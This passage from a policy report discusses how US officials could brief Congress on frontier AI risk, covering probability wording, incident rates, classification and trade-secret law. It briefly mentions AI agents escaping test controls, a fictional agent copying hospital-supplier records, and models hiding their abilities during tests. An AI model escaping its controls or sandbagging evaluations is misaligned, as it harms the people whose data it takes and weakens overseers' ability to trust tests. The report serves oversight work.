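| Probabilities | A range, a period, a definition of the event and a source | Members have to weigh this risk against others |
| Changes | What has moved since the last briefing, and why | A higher estimate may reflect better tests and not greater danger |

Capability trends can mislead when a test becomes too easy. If one model scores 97 out of 100, its successor can gain at most three points however much better it is, so the line on the chart flattens. Officials should then say that the test has reached its limit and introduce a harder one. They should run both for a while so that readers can relate the old scores to the new ones.

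Briefings should present safeguard figures with similar care. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of attempts to obtain dangerous instructions. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Legislators would learn more from how much time and skill testers needed to get past the safeguards.

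A scenario breaks a frightening outcome into steps that officials can examine separately. For an AI-assisted biological attack, a model would have to give useful help, its safeguards would have to fail, and someone who wanted to kill would need access to it. That person would then have to make the agent and release it effectively. Tests provide evidence on the first two steps. Evidence on intent comes mainly from intelligence agencies, and evidence on making and releasing the agent is thin. Setting out the steps shows legislators which parts of an estimate rest on measurement and which on judgement.

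*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, already requires intelligence analysts to say whether a major judgement differs from earlier ones and to explain what new information or reasoning led to the change. Analysts must also name, where appropriate, indicators that would change the judgement. In an AI briefing, one such indicator might be the first model that lets untrained people complete a laboratory task they previously could not.

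### The 2022 precedent

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is probably the closest federal law comes to requiring briefings to Congress on the ongoing risk from AI. As codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, it requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on global catastrophic and existential risk, meaning risks to civilisation as a whole and risks of human extinction. Its examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from emerging technologies, but it does not name AI.

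The required contents resemble the standing risk template. The assessment must include expert estimates of the likelihood and consequences of catastrophe over the next 30 years, a forecast of how the risk will change over the next ten, explanations for lay readers and recommendations for legislation. The Secretary must also explain what limits the assessment and how further research or new powers could help. The Act requires separate estimates for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible".

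The reporting schedule suits volcanic risk better than AI risk. The first report was due by 23 December 2023 and another is due every ten years, so the next deadline is in December 2033. According to The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), the Department of Homeland Security published the first assessment in late October 2024, about ten months late. The report goes to the Senate's homeland security committee, the House's transport and infrastructure committee and both armed services committees. None of these committees would receive CAISI's annual report or incident notices under the AI bills.

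The Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, goes further than most reporting duties by requiring officials to add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to federal emergency plans, test it in a national exercise and then report the results to Congress. Legislators could use a similar exercise for a stolen or uncontrolled model to learn things about the government's readiness that they could not learn from any risk estimate.

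#### What RAND concluded about AI

The Department of Homeland Security commissioned *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) from a research centre run by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. Willis and colleagues concluded that AI mainly amplifies other dangers, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It could do this through malicious use or through failures that are hard to detect and correct. They also warned that AI could destabilise economies, governments and critical infrastructure.

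They were sceptical that AI would cause a global catastrophe soon. They found inadequate evidence that its effects on other risks would lead to one in the period they studied, and no compelling evidence that humans could lose control to AI altogether within 30 years.

These conclusions concern disasters on a global scale, far above the FRONTIER Act's threshold for catastrophic risk. A reader could accept all of Willis and colleagues' conclusions and still expect an incident that crosses the lower threshold. Their evidence also predates the incidents of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face was far from a global catastrophe, but it provides evidence about how AI agents behave outside their controls, and the assessment had little evidence on that subject.

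#### What RAND declined to quantify

Willis and colleagues estimated that an asteroid large enough to devastate a city arrives about every 100 years, and one large enough for global devastation about every 10 million years. For AI, they gave no probability of their own and called the likelihood "deeply uncertain", meaning that experts cannot agree on how the causes are related, on the odds or on how to value the outcomes.

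They gave two main reasons for not building the assessment around probabilities. Evidence on several of the risks is sparse, and they doubted that even a structured survey of experts could make up for this where a risk is very new. They also thought ranking such different dangers by a single number would hide more information than it conveyed. They preferred to describe how each catastrophe might unfold, which shows where governments could intervene.

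In 2022 the median answer among 559 machine learning researchers was a 5% chance that advanced AI's long-run effect on humanity would be extremely bad. The median was also 5% in an identical survey in 2016, and 2% in a similar one in 2019. In a further study, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. Only this last estimate has a deadline, so a legislator who saw just the numbers might take the repeated 5% for agreement, without knowing that the respondents had answered different questions.

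*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions, see how the group responded and answer again. The experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. These risks overlap, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. A reader who has only the headline figure might well do that and conclude that there is at least a 70% chance of one or more of the risks causing a catastrophe. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) also used the Delphi method, but asked 24 experts which legal and policy measures looked most promising.

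Legislators have to divide money and attention among risks, and without an official estimate they will use their own guesses or an advocate's. Willis and colleagues are right that a single figure for "AI catastrophe" would convey false precision, so a centre could reasonably decline to give one. It could still estimate the chance of narrower events, such as a downloadable model passing a stated weapons test within 12 months. Where it gives a range, it should say whether the range reflects disagreement among experts or the uncertainty in one team's estimate. Where it can't give a range, it should follow the 2022 Act and explain what evidence is missing.

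### Words for likelihood and confidence

Officials often prefer words to numbers because words commit them to less. In 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, later recalled that he had meant a chance of about 65%. A senior State Department reader had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him what they had meant, their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%.

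In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing probabilities as percentages in two of its main product lines, but later dropped the experiment, according to the CIA. US intelligence agencies now use fixed phrases, each assigned a range of probabilities. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) permits two sets of these phrases and strongly encourages analysts not to mix them.

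| Phrase | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

An AI briefing should print the numerical range beside a likelihood phrase every time, because readers may not know the scale behind it. In a 2014 study by David Budescu and colleagues, people in 24 countries took the likelihood phrases of the UN's climate panel to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the range beside the phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning. A legislator who reads both climate and intelligence reports could also easily confuse their scales, since the climate panel uses "very likely" for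 90% or more, while an intelligence analyst may use it for 80%.

ODNI's probability scale is too coarse for rare disasters. "Remote" covers both a 1% and a 5% chance. If those were yearly risks, the chance of at least one disaster in a decade would be about 10% at the lower figure and 40% at the higher. The scale has no phrase for chances below 1%, where many catastrophic scenarios may belong. For those scenarios, officials should give only the number and the period it covers.

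#### Confidence ratings

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence depends on the evidence behind a judgement. A forecaster can give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads and have high confidence in that figure. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

Analysts can also state their confidence in a judgement and omit likelihood altogether. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* discusses a US intelligence estimate that expressed "high confidence" that Iran would be unable to produce enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. That statement shows how sure the analysts were of their judgement but gives no probability for the event.

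Separating likelihood from confidence has not solved the problem. A 2019 paper released by the National Intelligence University (2024) found that the directive had never defined high, moderate or low confidence. Agencies all gave most weight to the quality of their sources, but some also considered how many assumptions they had made, how hard the question was or whether someone might be deceiving them. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper also points out that some combinations of likelihood and confidence make no sense. An analyst cannot say with low confidence that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, because weak evidence would not support near-certainty.

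CAISI is not an intelligence agency, so these standards do not bind it, but it could adopt the useful parts and define the confidence ratings itself. High confidence could mean that officials had checked a claim against records the developer does not control. Moderate could mean that the developer's documents support the claim but nobody outside the company has checked them, and low could mean that the claim rests on one person's account. Two officials applying these definitions to the same evidence should usually reach the same rating, and legislators would know what each rating meant.

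### Counts and rates

A yearly total of incidents can suggest the wrong trend, even though it looks like the simplest figure in a briefing. The table below uses invented figures. An agent run is one task that an AI agent carries out from start to finish.

| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored agent runs | 1 million | 10 million |
| Incidents detected | 4 | 12 |
| Detected incidents per million runs | 4 | 1.2 |
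| Share of incidents that monitoring catches | 25% | 75% |
| Estimated incidents, including missed ones | 16 | 16 |
| Estimated incidents per million runs | 16 | 1.6 |

The count of detected incidents triples, but the number of runs grows tenfold, so the detected rate falls by 70%. Journalists would probably report the higher count as a sign that AI was becoming more dangerous. If monitoring also improved as the table assumes, the true number of incidents did not change and the true rate fell by 90%. Officials will seldom know so precisely what share of incidents is detected, but they can say whether monitoring has improved.

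Small totals also vary by chance. If incidents were independent and equally frequent in both years, 16 of them would split 12 to 4, or more unevenly, about 8% of the time. A legislator should not read much into a change of that size without other evidence.

The count still matters because it better measures how much harm there is to deal with. A low rate does not help the people harmed in 12 incidents, and the emergency services have to deal with every case. The rate better measures whether each use is becoming safer, but it depends on the unit. If a typical run lengthens from ten minutes to ten hours, each run has far more opportunity to go wrong, and incidents per hour would be a fairer measure.

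Published figures on AI incidents often lack a denominator. *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane's policy paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, cites more than 10,000 safety incidents that news outlets had recorded since 2014. That is a good reason to investigate incidents, but the total depends partly on how many people use AI and how hard journalists look for failures. Mitchell (2025), in *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks*, quotes a CSET report that attributes a surge in incidents to wider use of AI and infers that prevention may be falling short. But wider use could produce a surge even while prevention improved.

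The centre would need usage figures from developers to calculate a rate, but these are not among the few facts that the FRONTIER Act requires in an incident report. Until officials have these figures, they should use the briefing to give legislators the count, tell them that the rate is unknown, and describe any change in reporting rules or monitoring since the previous year.

### A specimen incident briefing

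The company, model and events in this example are fictional.

> On 3 March an AI agent escaped a test at Larkfield AI and copied files from a hospital supplier, apparently by accident. Larkfield noticed on 5 March, stopped the agent that day and told the centre on 6 March. The agent ran on Larkfield-4, an unreleased model used only inside the company. Nobody has confirmed that every copy of the agent is gone. It copied 2,000 staff records. Its password also opened patient records, but it is very unlikely (5–20%) that the agent copied them. Confidence is high on the staff records, which the supplier's logs show, and moderate on the patient records, because some logs are missing. The reason the test's barriers failed is still unknown, and the next update is due on 13 March. The centre asked Larkfield to preserve its logs. The Secretary considered restricting the model and decided against it.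 Legislators need to decide whether to question Larkfield before it resumes testing on 20 March.

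## Handling classified material

The Larkfield briefing could go to any legislator because nothing in it is secret. If an intelligence agency then intercepted a foreign officer discussing the copied files, officials would classify that fact to protect the interception, and most congressional staff could not read the most important line in the briefing.

### Why AI findings become classified

Classified information is information that an authorised official has decided would damage national security if it became public. The basic rules come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009. The order sets three levels according to the harm that disclosure could cause: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Officials may classify information only if it concerns certain subjects, including intelligence sources and methods,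 weapons of mass destruction, and weaknesses in systems that matter to national security.

Results from weapons-related tests of AI models may be classified. When evaluators test whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, the full results show which steps the model gets right. The questions may be secret too, because a good question reveals which step government chemists consider hardest. A statement that the model passed or failed is much less useful to an attacker, so officials can often release the conclusion and withhold the test.

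Findings about foreign developers are usually secret because disclosing them could reveal how an agency obtained them. Even a seemingly harmless statement can expose a source. If only six people at a foreign laboratory knew it had copied an American model, a statement that it had done so would show the laboratory's security staff where to look for a spy.

A weakness is sensitive only while someone can still exploit it. The order tells officials to set a date or event for declassification where they can, and the completion of a repair is an obvious choice. The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. This rule would apply to a centre that had overlooked a danger, but legislators can hardly enforce it without seeing the document.

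### Who may classify, and a company's own findings

The President, the Vice President and the officials they authorise can classify new information. A 2009 presidential order gave the Secretary of Commerce this power up to the Secret level. CAISI's director would need the Secretary to delegate it. The centre's staff would more often copy a marking from material that another agency had already classified. They could not remove that marking, so the Energy Department or an intelligence agency may decide how much of a CAISI report legislators can read.

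The executive order covers information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. If a developer discovers on its own that its model can help make a pathogen, the government generally cannot classify that finding, but it can classify CAISI's analysis of it. The company might therefore be free to discuss the danger publicly while a senator's aide could not read the government's assessment. However, a company that used secret government test questions under a security agreement would have to protect the results.

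Nuclear weapons are an exception. The Atomic Energy Act restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and the government has long maintained that this includes data that private individuals produce without its help. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, although the writer said he had used unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the law can apply to privately produced data. The question could arise again if an AI model worked out part of a warhead design from public sources.

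### How a member gets access

Members of Congress have access to classified information by virtue of their office and do not need security clearances, although House members must first sign an oath not to disclose it. A House Science Committee member who wanted to read a secret CAISI test result would still face several obstacles.

1. The member would need to show a need to know, meaning that the information bears on the member's official work. The executive branch normally judges this for documents it holds, and a seat on the committee that oversees CAISI would be a strong argument. If the House Intelligence Committee held the document, the member would have to ask that committee, which could refuse.
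2. The member would have to read it in a secure room, leave phones outside and usually leave any notes behind.
3. Any aide who came along would need a clearance, which requires a background investigation, and a need to know. Since 2021 each senator has been able to have one personal aide cleared for the most sensitive intelligence. The House has generally limited personal aides to Top Secret, which by itself does not cover intelligence held in special compartments.
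4. Afterwards the member could discuss the result only with people who had the same access, in a secure place. The member could not cite it in an open hearing to explain a vote.

The third hurdle is probably the most serious for AI. Members rely on aides to read technical documents and draft bills, and a committee that rarely handles classified material may have few aides who both hold a security clearance and understand machine learning.

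Nuclear weapons data has its own classification system. The Energy Department decides when to declassify the data, and the Defense Department must agree if the data mainly concerns the military use of weapons. Staff generally need an Energy Department clearance to see the data, and the most sensitive data requires a Q clearance. A CAISI report on biological, chemical and nuclear risks could therefore contain a chapter that an aide with an ordinary Top Secret clearance could not read. Officials could avoid delaying the whole report by putting the nuclear chapter in a separate annex.

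### The duty to inform the intelligence committees

The National Security Act requires the President to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities. The heads of agencies involved in intelligence have a similar duty, which expressly includes reporting significant failures. They must fulfill it with due regard for protecting sensitive sources and methods, and agencies have sometimes relied on this requirement to delay or limit what they tell the committees.

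In a covert action, the government tries to influence events abroad while hiding its role. The President must normally report covert actions to both intelligence committees, but in extraordinary circumstances may tell only eight people: the two party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Since 2010 the President has had to give written reasons for limiting notice and reconsider the limit within 180 days. The other committee members must also receive a general description of what the eight have been told.

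These duties would cover only some AI findings. If the National Security Agency learned that a foreign service had stolen an American model, it would probably have to tell the intelligence committees. But CAISI is not an intelligence agency, and testing a company's model with the company's consent is not obviously an intelligence activity. The Super Intelligence Force's status is less clear. As Director of National Intelligence, its head, Jay Clayton, must inform the committees about intelligence activities, but a conversation between the force and an AI company may not count as one.

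### When recipients cannot consult anyone

In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a White House briefing on a secret programme to collect communications without warrants. The administration had told only a handful of legislators about it. That day Rockefeller wrote by hand to Vice President Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel. He added: "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities." He kept a sealed copy of the letter and released it in December 2005, after the *New York Times* had revealed the programme.

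Senator Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chair, replied that Rockefeller had supported the programme in briefings and that a senator had many ways to pressure the executive. Roberts was partly right, since Rockefeller could have asked for more meetings or for permission to bring in a lawyer. But most of a senator's stronger tools, such as cutting off funding, require the votes of colleagues, and Rockefeller could not tell his colleagues why he wanted their support.

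Representative Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, later argued that the administration should have told both full committees about the programme, because it collected intelligence and the exception allowing more limited briefings covered only covert action. The Congressional Research Service reached a similar view in January 2006.

The AI Incident Reporting Act could leave the people it informs unable to consult their staff, as Rockefeller was. The bill directs the Secretary of Commerce to inform named "individuals" but does not specify whether they may tell their committees or staff. A leader who heard that a model had hidden its abilities during a test would need a specialist's help to judge whether that was alarming. Six of the ten people on the bill's list also belong to the group of eight for covert action. The bill leaves out the other two, who are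 the senior minority members of the intelligence committees, as Rockefeller and Harman were.

### Secret findings and the committees that write AI law

The members most likely to hear a secret finding often do not write AI law. The table shows who would have a legal claim to each of four kinds of finding.

| Secret finding | Who holds it | Who must hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign service has stolen a US model | An intelligence agency | The intelligence committees, under existing law |
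| A model passes a classified weapons test | CAISI | No committee now; possibly House Science and Senate Commerce, in a yearly report under the AI Security and Innovation Act |
| Secret evidence supports an emergency order | The Secretary of Commerce | Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce and both Judiciary committees, under the FRONTIER Act, though only in summary |
| A developer reports an imminent risk | The Secretary of Commerce | Four party leaders and six committee chairs, under the AI Incident Reporting Act |

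In the first case, the Commerce committees might spend months on a bill about model security without knowing of the theft. Members of the intelligence committees would know, but they could not tell the bill's authors why a clause was too weak unless the executive or their own committee let them share the information. AI law is also spread across many committees. Saxena reports that the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight committees in the House alone if it had been filed as one bill.

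A recent dispute over Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, shows how secrecy can divide committees investigating the same subject. House Republicans dropped the Intelligence Committee from a closed session with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, scheduled for 1 December 2026, according to *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang* (Solender and Curi, 2026). The Foreign Affairs Committee and a select committee on China were still included. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said its regular intelligence briefings made it "uniquely positioned" to ask how Nvidia's best chips had reached China.

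Republicans said the two remaining committees would cover unclassified matters and the Intelligence Committee would hold its own classified session. Its chair, Rick Crawford, said that classified material might otherwise come up in the unclassified sessions, according to International Business Times' *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026). The risk is real because a well-informed question can reveal what the questioner knows. But a Democratic spokesperson said that Crawford had not yet formally requested the classified interview. Separating the sessions protects secrets but excludes the best-informed members from the unclassified hearing, and it works poorly if the classified session never takes place.

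### What the drafts say about secrets

Of the three main drafts, only the FRONTIER Act has a clause on the form of material sent to Congress. Everything the Secretary sends the committees about emergency orders, including the six-monthly report, must be unclassified "to the maximum extent practicable" but may include a classified annex. The clause leaves the Secretary to judge what is practicable.

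The yearly incident report under the same bill has no such clause. It must omit security-sensitive details, and the bill provides no annex for them. If the year's most serious incident was secret, a legislator could read the whole report without learning that anything was missing. The Under Secretary must also limit access to developers' reports to "personnel with a specific need to know". An official could argue that legislators are not personnel in order to keep a report from a committee, though adding a sentence that preserves congressional access could prevent this.

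As written, the bill could let a developer see more of the evidence behind an emergency order than Congress. A developer that challenges an order at a hearing is entitled to all the information on which the Secretary relied, with no exception for classified intelligence. The committees are entitled only to the order, a statement of its basis and any technical assessment. A Secretary would probably avoid relying on classified evidence, or seek an arrangement for cleared company lawyers.

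Secrecy can also delay the public report on a new model. If a developer supplies the model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, for example to an intelligence agency, the developer may give the report to the Under Secretary and postpone publication until a wider release. The bill does not require that Congress receive a copy in the meantime.

The AI Incident Reporting Act gives the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set up procedures that protect classified and other sensitive information from unauthorised disclosure. The Secretary may share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, which must follow the same protections. The bill does not specify whether notices to Congress should be written or spoken, classified or unclassified. A secure telephone call to each of the ten recipients would seem to comply, but it would leave them with no document to show a cleared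 aide.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would let CAISI run classified tests, and the yearly report to Congress must focus on the emerging capabilities "most critical or relevant" to national security. Officials are most likely to classify these findings, yet the draft has no clause on a classified annex. It doesn't forbid one, so officials could still send it. They could also describe the capabilities so vaguely that the public report revealed nothing, and the committees could cite no provision in the draft when they asked for more.

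### Remedies

A public report with a classified annex is the simplest remedy. The public part lets anyone check the main conclusions, and the annex gives cleared readers the evidence. The clause should require the public part to disclose the annex's existence and, where possible, its subject. It should also name the committees that receive the annex, because sending it only to the intelligence committees would repeat the original problem.

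Annexes also tend to stay secret. A congressional inquiry into the 11 September 2001 attacks finished its report in December 2002, but 28 pages on possible foreign support for the hijackers were kept secret. Members of Congress could read those pages in a secure room, but the public saw them only in July 2016, with some passages still blacked out. For AI, a clause could require officials to review each annex every year and publish whatever no longer needs protection.

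Joint briefings would let members of the intelligence and Commerce committees hear the same account in one secure room. This is the most direct way to get secret information to the members who write the law. It needs no new institution, but the chairs would have to cooperate, and the Nvidia dispute shows that they may not. Although a statute cannot make the committees meet together, it can require the official to offer the same briefing to both and to invite the senior minority members.

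A select committee with cleared staff would go further. Congress tried this with nuclear weapons from 1946 to 1977 through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose nine members from each chamber could receive nuclear secrets and write nuclear legislation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", decades before Congress used the phrase for intelligence. The committee's members became experts, but critics argued that they also became promoters of the nuclear industry they oversaw. A small AI committee that met mostly in secret with a few large companies could also come to promote the industry it oversaw.

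*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls for a committee of both chambers to deal with AI systems that automate AI research. Lau and colleagues report that Senator Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee but lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and that Schumer has not taken a position. They describe a House select panel as an open question, while Solender and Curi report that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, is creating one.

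A select committee would help with secret findings only if its founding resolution gave it a secure room, cleared technical staff and the right to receive CAISI's classified work. Many select committees cannot send bills to the floor, so members who had seen the findings might still have to persuade other committees to act on them. A classified annex and a requirement to offer joint briefings would be cheaper and faster, and Congress could add both to any of the current drafts.

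### Release over the President's objection

Congress has procedures for publishing classified information against the President's wishes. Under a 1976 resolution, the Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to disclose information if it decides that doing so would serve the public interest. The President then has five days to object personally and in writing. If the President objects, the committee can refer the matter to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and votes. The House has a similar rule for its intelligence committee.

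As far as public records show, neither chamber has used its procedure to publish classified material over a President's objection. In January 2018, the House Intelligence Committee voted under its rule to release a Republican memo about surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, and President Trump agreed and declassified it. When the committee voted to release a Democratic reply, he objected at first, and the committee published a redacted version two weeks later without a vote of the House. The Senate Intelligence Committee released the summary of its report on CIA torture in December 2014, after eight months of negotiation over redactions.

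Both procedures belong to the intelligence committees. House Science and Senate Commerce, which would receive CAISI's reports, have no equivalent. They can ask the Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, to review a document within their jurisdiction and recommend its release, but the President makes the final decision.

A single member can also risk disclosing classified material alone. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The Supreme Court held in Gravel v. United States (1972) that the Constitution protected him and his aide for their actions at the meeting, but not for arranging private publication. A chamber can still punish its own members, and one who revealed how to get past a model's safeguards would deserve little sympathy. It would be much easier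 to defend a member who announced only that a dangerous model had failed a government test.

### Whether over-classification defeats oversight

Critics argue that officials classify far too much because they face penalties for revealing a secret but almost never for creating an unnecessary one. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that about three-quarters of the classified material he had read did not need to be secret. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told two senators in January 2022 that flaws in the classification system harmed national security by making it harder to share information in time. Secrecy also weakens a legislature's main sanction, publicity, because a senator who learns from classified material that officials ignored a warning can complain to them in private but can't ask voters to judge them.

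Security agencies reply that classification does not keep information from Congress, since members can read the classified version. This assumes that members can use what they read, which is doubtful when they cannot bring the aides who would explain it. The agencies also argue that an outsider cannot tell which facts are harmless, because an adversary may combine them with others to identify a source. This argument is strong for intelligence about foreign laboratories but much weaker for CAISI's tests of American models, where the developer already knows the result and no spy is at risk.

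The 2009 order generally requires officials to mark each paragraph of a classified document with its own level, so a Top Secret report may contain many unclassified paragraphs. Without any change in the law, a committee that receives such a report can ask CAISI for those paragraphs as a separate document, which uncleared staff could read the same day.

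## Handling commercially sensitive material

Officials do not classify most of what a developer tells a government centre, so the developer's claims of commercial confidentiality will hinder a full briefing more often than classification will. Companies make these claims about trade secrets, details that would help an attacker, and facts that are only embarrassing.

### What companies ask to withhold

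A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep private. Suppose a model learns to hide its abilities during tests, and the developer traces the behaviour to a new training method. The incident report may describe the method in enough detail for a competitor to copy it. Legislators need to know that training caused the problem and whether other companies train models in a similar way, but they seldom need the technical details of the method.

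If an intruder copied a model's weights through a flaw in widely used software, naming the flaw in a report would help other intruders exploit it. That detail stops being sensitive once the flaw is repaired, but a training method can stay valuable for years.

Suppose an engineer warned twice that a test system had a connection to the internet, and managers postponed the repair to meet a launch date. That fact could not help a rival build a better model, or help an attacker after the repair. The company might lose customers if it came out, but legislators have a strong interest in knowing it because it bears on whether the company can be trusted to police itself.

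The same sentence can belong to two of these categories at different times. "The intruder used a password that staff had asked managers to change in March" is a security detail until someone changes the password, and an embarrassment afterwards. Officials can sort confidentiality claims by asking the company who could use the information, how they could use it, and when the danger would end. If the company can cite only the prospect of press coverage, it has not identified a secret.

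### The Trade Secrets Act and public-records law

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets or confidential business data unless the law authorises the disclosure. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. Prosecutions are rare, but a CAISI scientist who knows of the act may still refuse to answer a senator's question about a company until a lawyer approves. The act does not mention Congress, but a statute that requires officials to give legislators specified information counts as legal authorisation. A briefing duty that expressly covers incident details would therefore largely remove the scientist's legal concern, while a duty to report on "risks" in general would leave it unclear whether those details could be shared.

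The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records. Agencies may withhold them only under one of nine exemptions, or one of three exclusions for law enforcement records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (2023). The fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. Companies no longer have to show, as lower courts had required, that release would cause substantial competitive harm.

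That change makes it easier to withhold embarrassing facts, but two limits remain. Since 2016, to withhold information, an agency has also had to foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. The information must also be commercial in itself. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the risk of losing business from publicity was not enough to make the names of firms supplying execution drugs commercial. A developer's name on an incident report may be similarly hard to withhold.

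### Congress's right to see it

FOIA governs what information the public can demand from agencies. It states that it "is not authority to withhold information from Congress", so an agency cannot refuse a committee by citing the exemption for trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* notes that the agency can still rely on another ground, such as executive privilege.

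Companies have gone to court to keep trade secrets from committees and lost. In 1975 Representative John Moss, on behalf of his oversight subcommittee, asked the Federal Trade Commission for companies' data on natural gas reserves. The commission's chairman warned him that several companies considered the data highly sensitive but agreed to supply it ten days later, according to *Ashland Oil, Inc. v. FTC*. Ashland Oil sued to stop the transfer and failed. In a later case involving Owens-Corning, the D.C. Circuit repeated that the commission could not deny Congress documents containing trade secrets, and that giving them to Congress was not a public disclosure.

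In *Federal Trade Commission v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corporation*, the trial judge ordered the commission to tell Owens-Corning immediately, by telephone and in writing, whenever Congress asked for the company's documents. The D.C. Circuit refused to keep that condition, over Judge Wald's dissent. A developer therefore cannot assume that it will be told before a committee receives its data, though a briefing statute could require notice without letting the company delay the transfer.

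Some statutes specify whether an agency may share trade secrets with congressional committees. The law that bars the National Transportation Safety Board from disclosing trade secrets, for example, makes an exception for committees with jurisdiction, according to Covington's *When Congress Seeks Cos. Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (2022). Neither of the federal AI bills discussed below has a similar exception.

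#### Single members

A member who chairs no committee has a weaker claim. In Murphy v. Department of the Army (1979), the D.C. Circuit held that FOIA's provision on Congress also covers individual members acting in their official capacity, because each takes part in making law. The Justice Department has never accepted this. Its *FOIA Update* argues that the Constitution defines Congress as the Senate and the House, so an agency may withhold exempt records from a single member, though it should not do so lightly. The department's *Requests by Individual Members of Congress for Executive Branch Information* (2019) reserves the normal process of negotiation for committees, subcommittees and their chairs, and offers other members "sympathetic consideration".

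The Congressional Research Service explains that the two readings have produced little litigation because agencies and members usually negotiate, or a chair asks on a member's behalf. A request through the chair helps only members whose chair is willing to make it. From January 2027 Republicans will not hold the chairs, so under the department's reading a Republican administration could refuse to give its own party's senior member on the House Science Committee a document that it had to give the Democratic chair.

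Americans for Prosperity's *Turning transparency into secrecy* proposes adding "or any member thereof" to FOIA's sentence about Congress. The House passed such a change in 2021, but the Senate did not. The change would give all 535 members of Congress a right to a developer's secrets, which is hard to justify for a training method. A briefing statute could solve most of the problem while disclosing secrets to fewer people, by naming the senior minority members as recipients alongside the chairs.

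### After a committee has the data

FOIA does not apply to Congress, so a journalist cannot use it to obtain a committee's copy. But the company loses most of its control over the document. A member can put it into a hearing record without facing a lawsuit or prosecution, as in the Pentagon Papers case, and courts presume that committees will handle confidential material responsibly. In practice, the committee's own rules protect the company. In the House, for example, a committee must vote before anyone releases evidence it took in closed session. Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Sensitive Data During Congressional Inquiries* advises companies to mark confidential material clearly and negotiate with the committee.

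A committee chair may still decide that the public should know. Lau and colleagues report that on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released Commerce Department licensing records showing approval for the sale of 150,000 AI chips to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba. They do not mention whether anyone had submitted the figures in confidence, but the release could make companies more cautious about what they tell the department.

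Export control law is a useful model for AI. It gives the relevant committees access to licensing information if either the chair or the senior minority member requests it, but forbids them to disclose what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest. A similar clause would widen access and bar a chair from publishing alone, although a court could do little about a member who ignored it during a hearing.

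If CAISI writes a paper about an incident for a committee, it keeps a copy in its files, where FOIA applies. Courts treat that copy as a congressional record, outside FOIA, only if Congress clearly and specifically claimed control of it from the start. According to the Congressional Research Service, an objection made after a lawsuit begins comes too late. A committee that wants the paper kept private should therefore say so in its request.

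### What the AI texts protect

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
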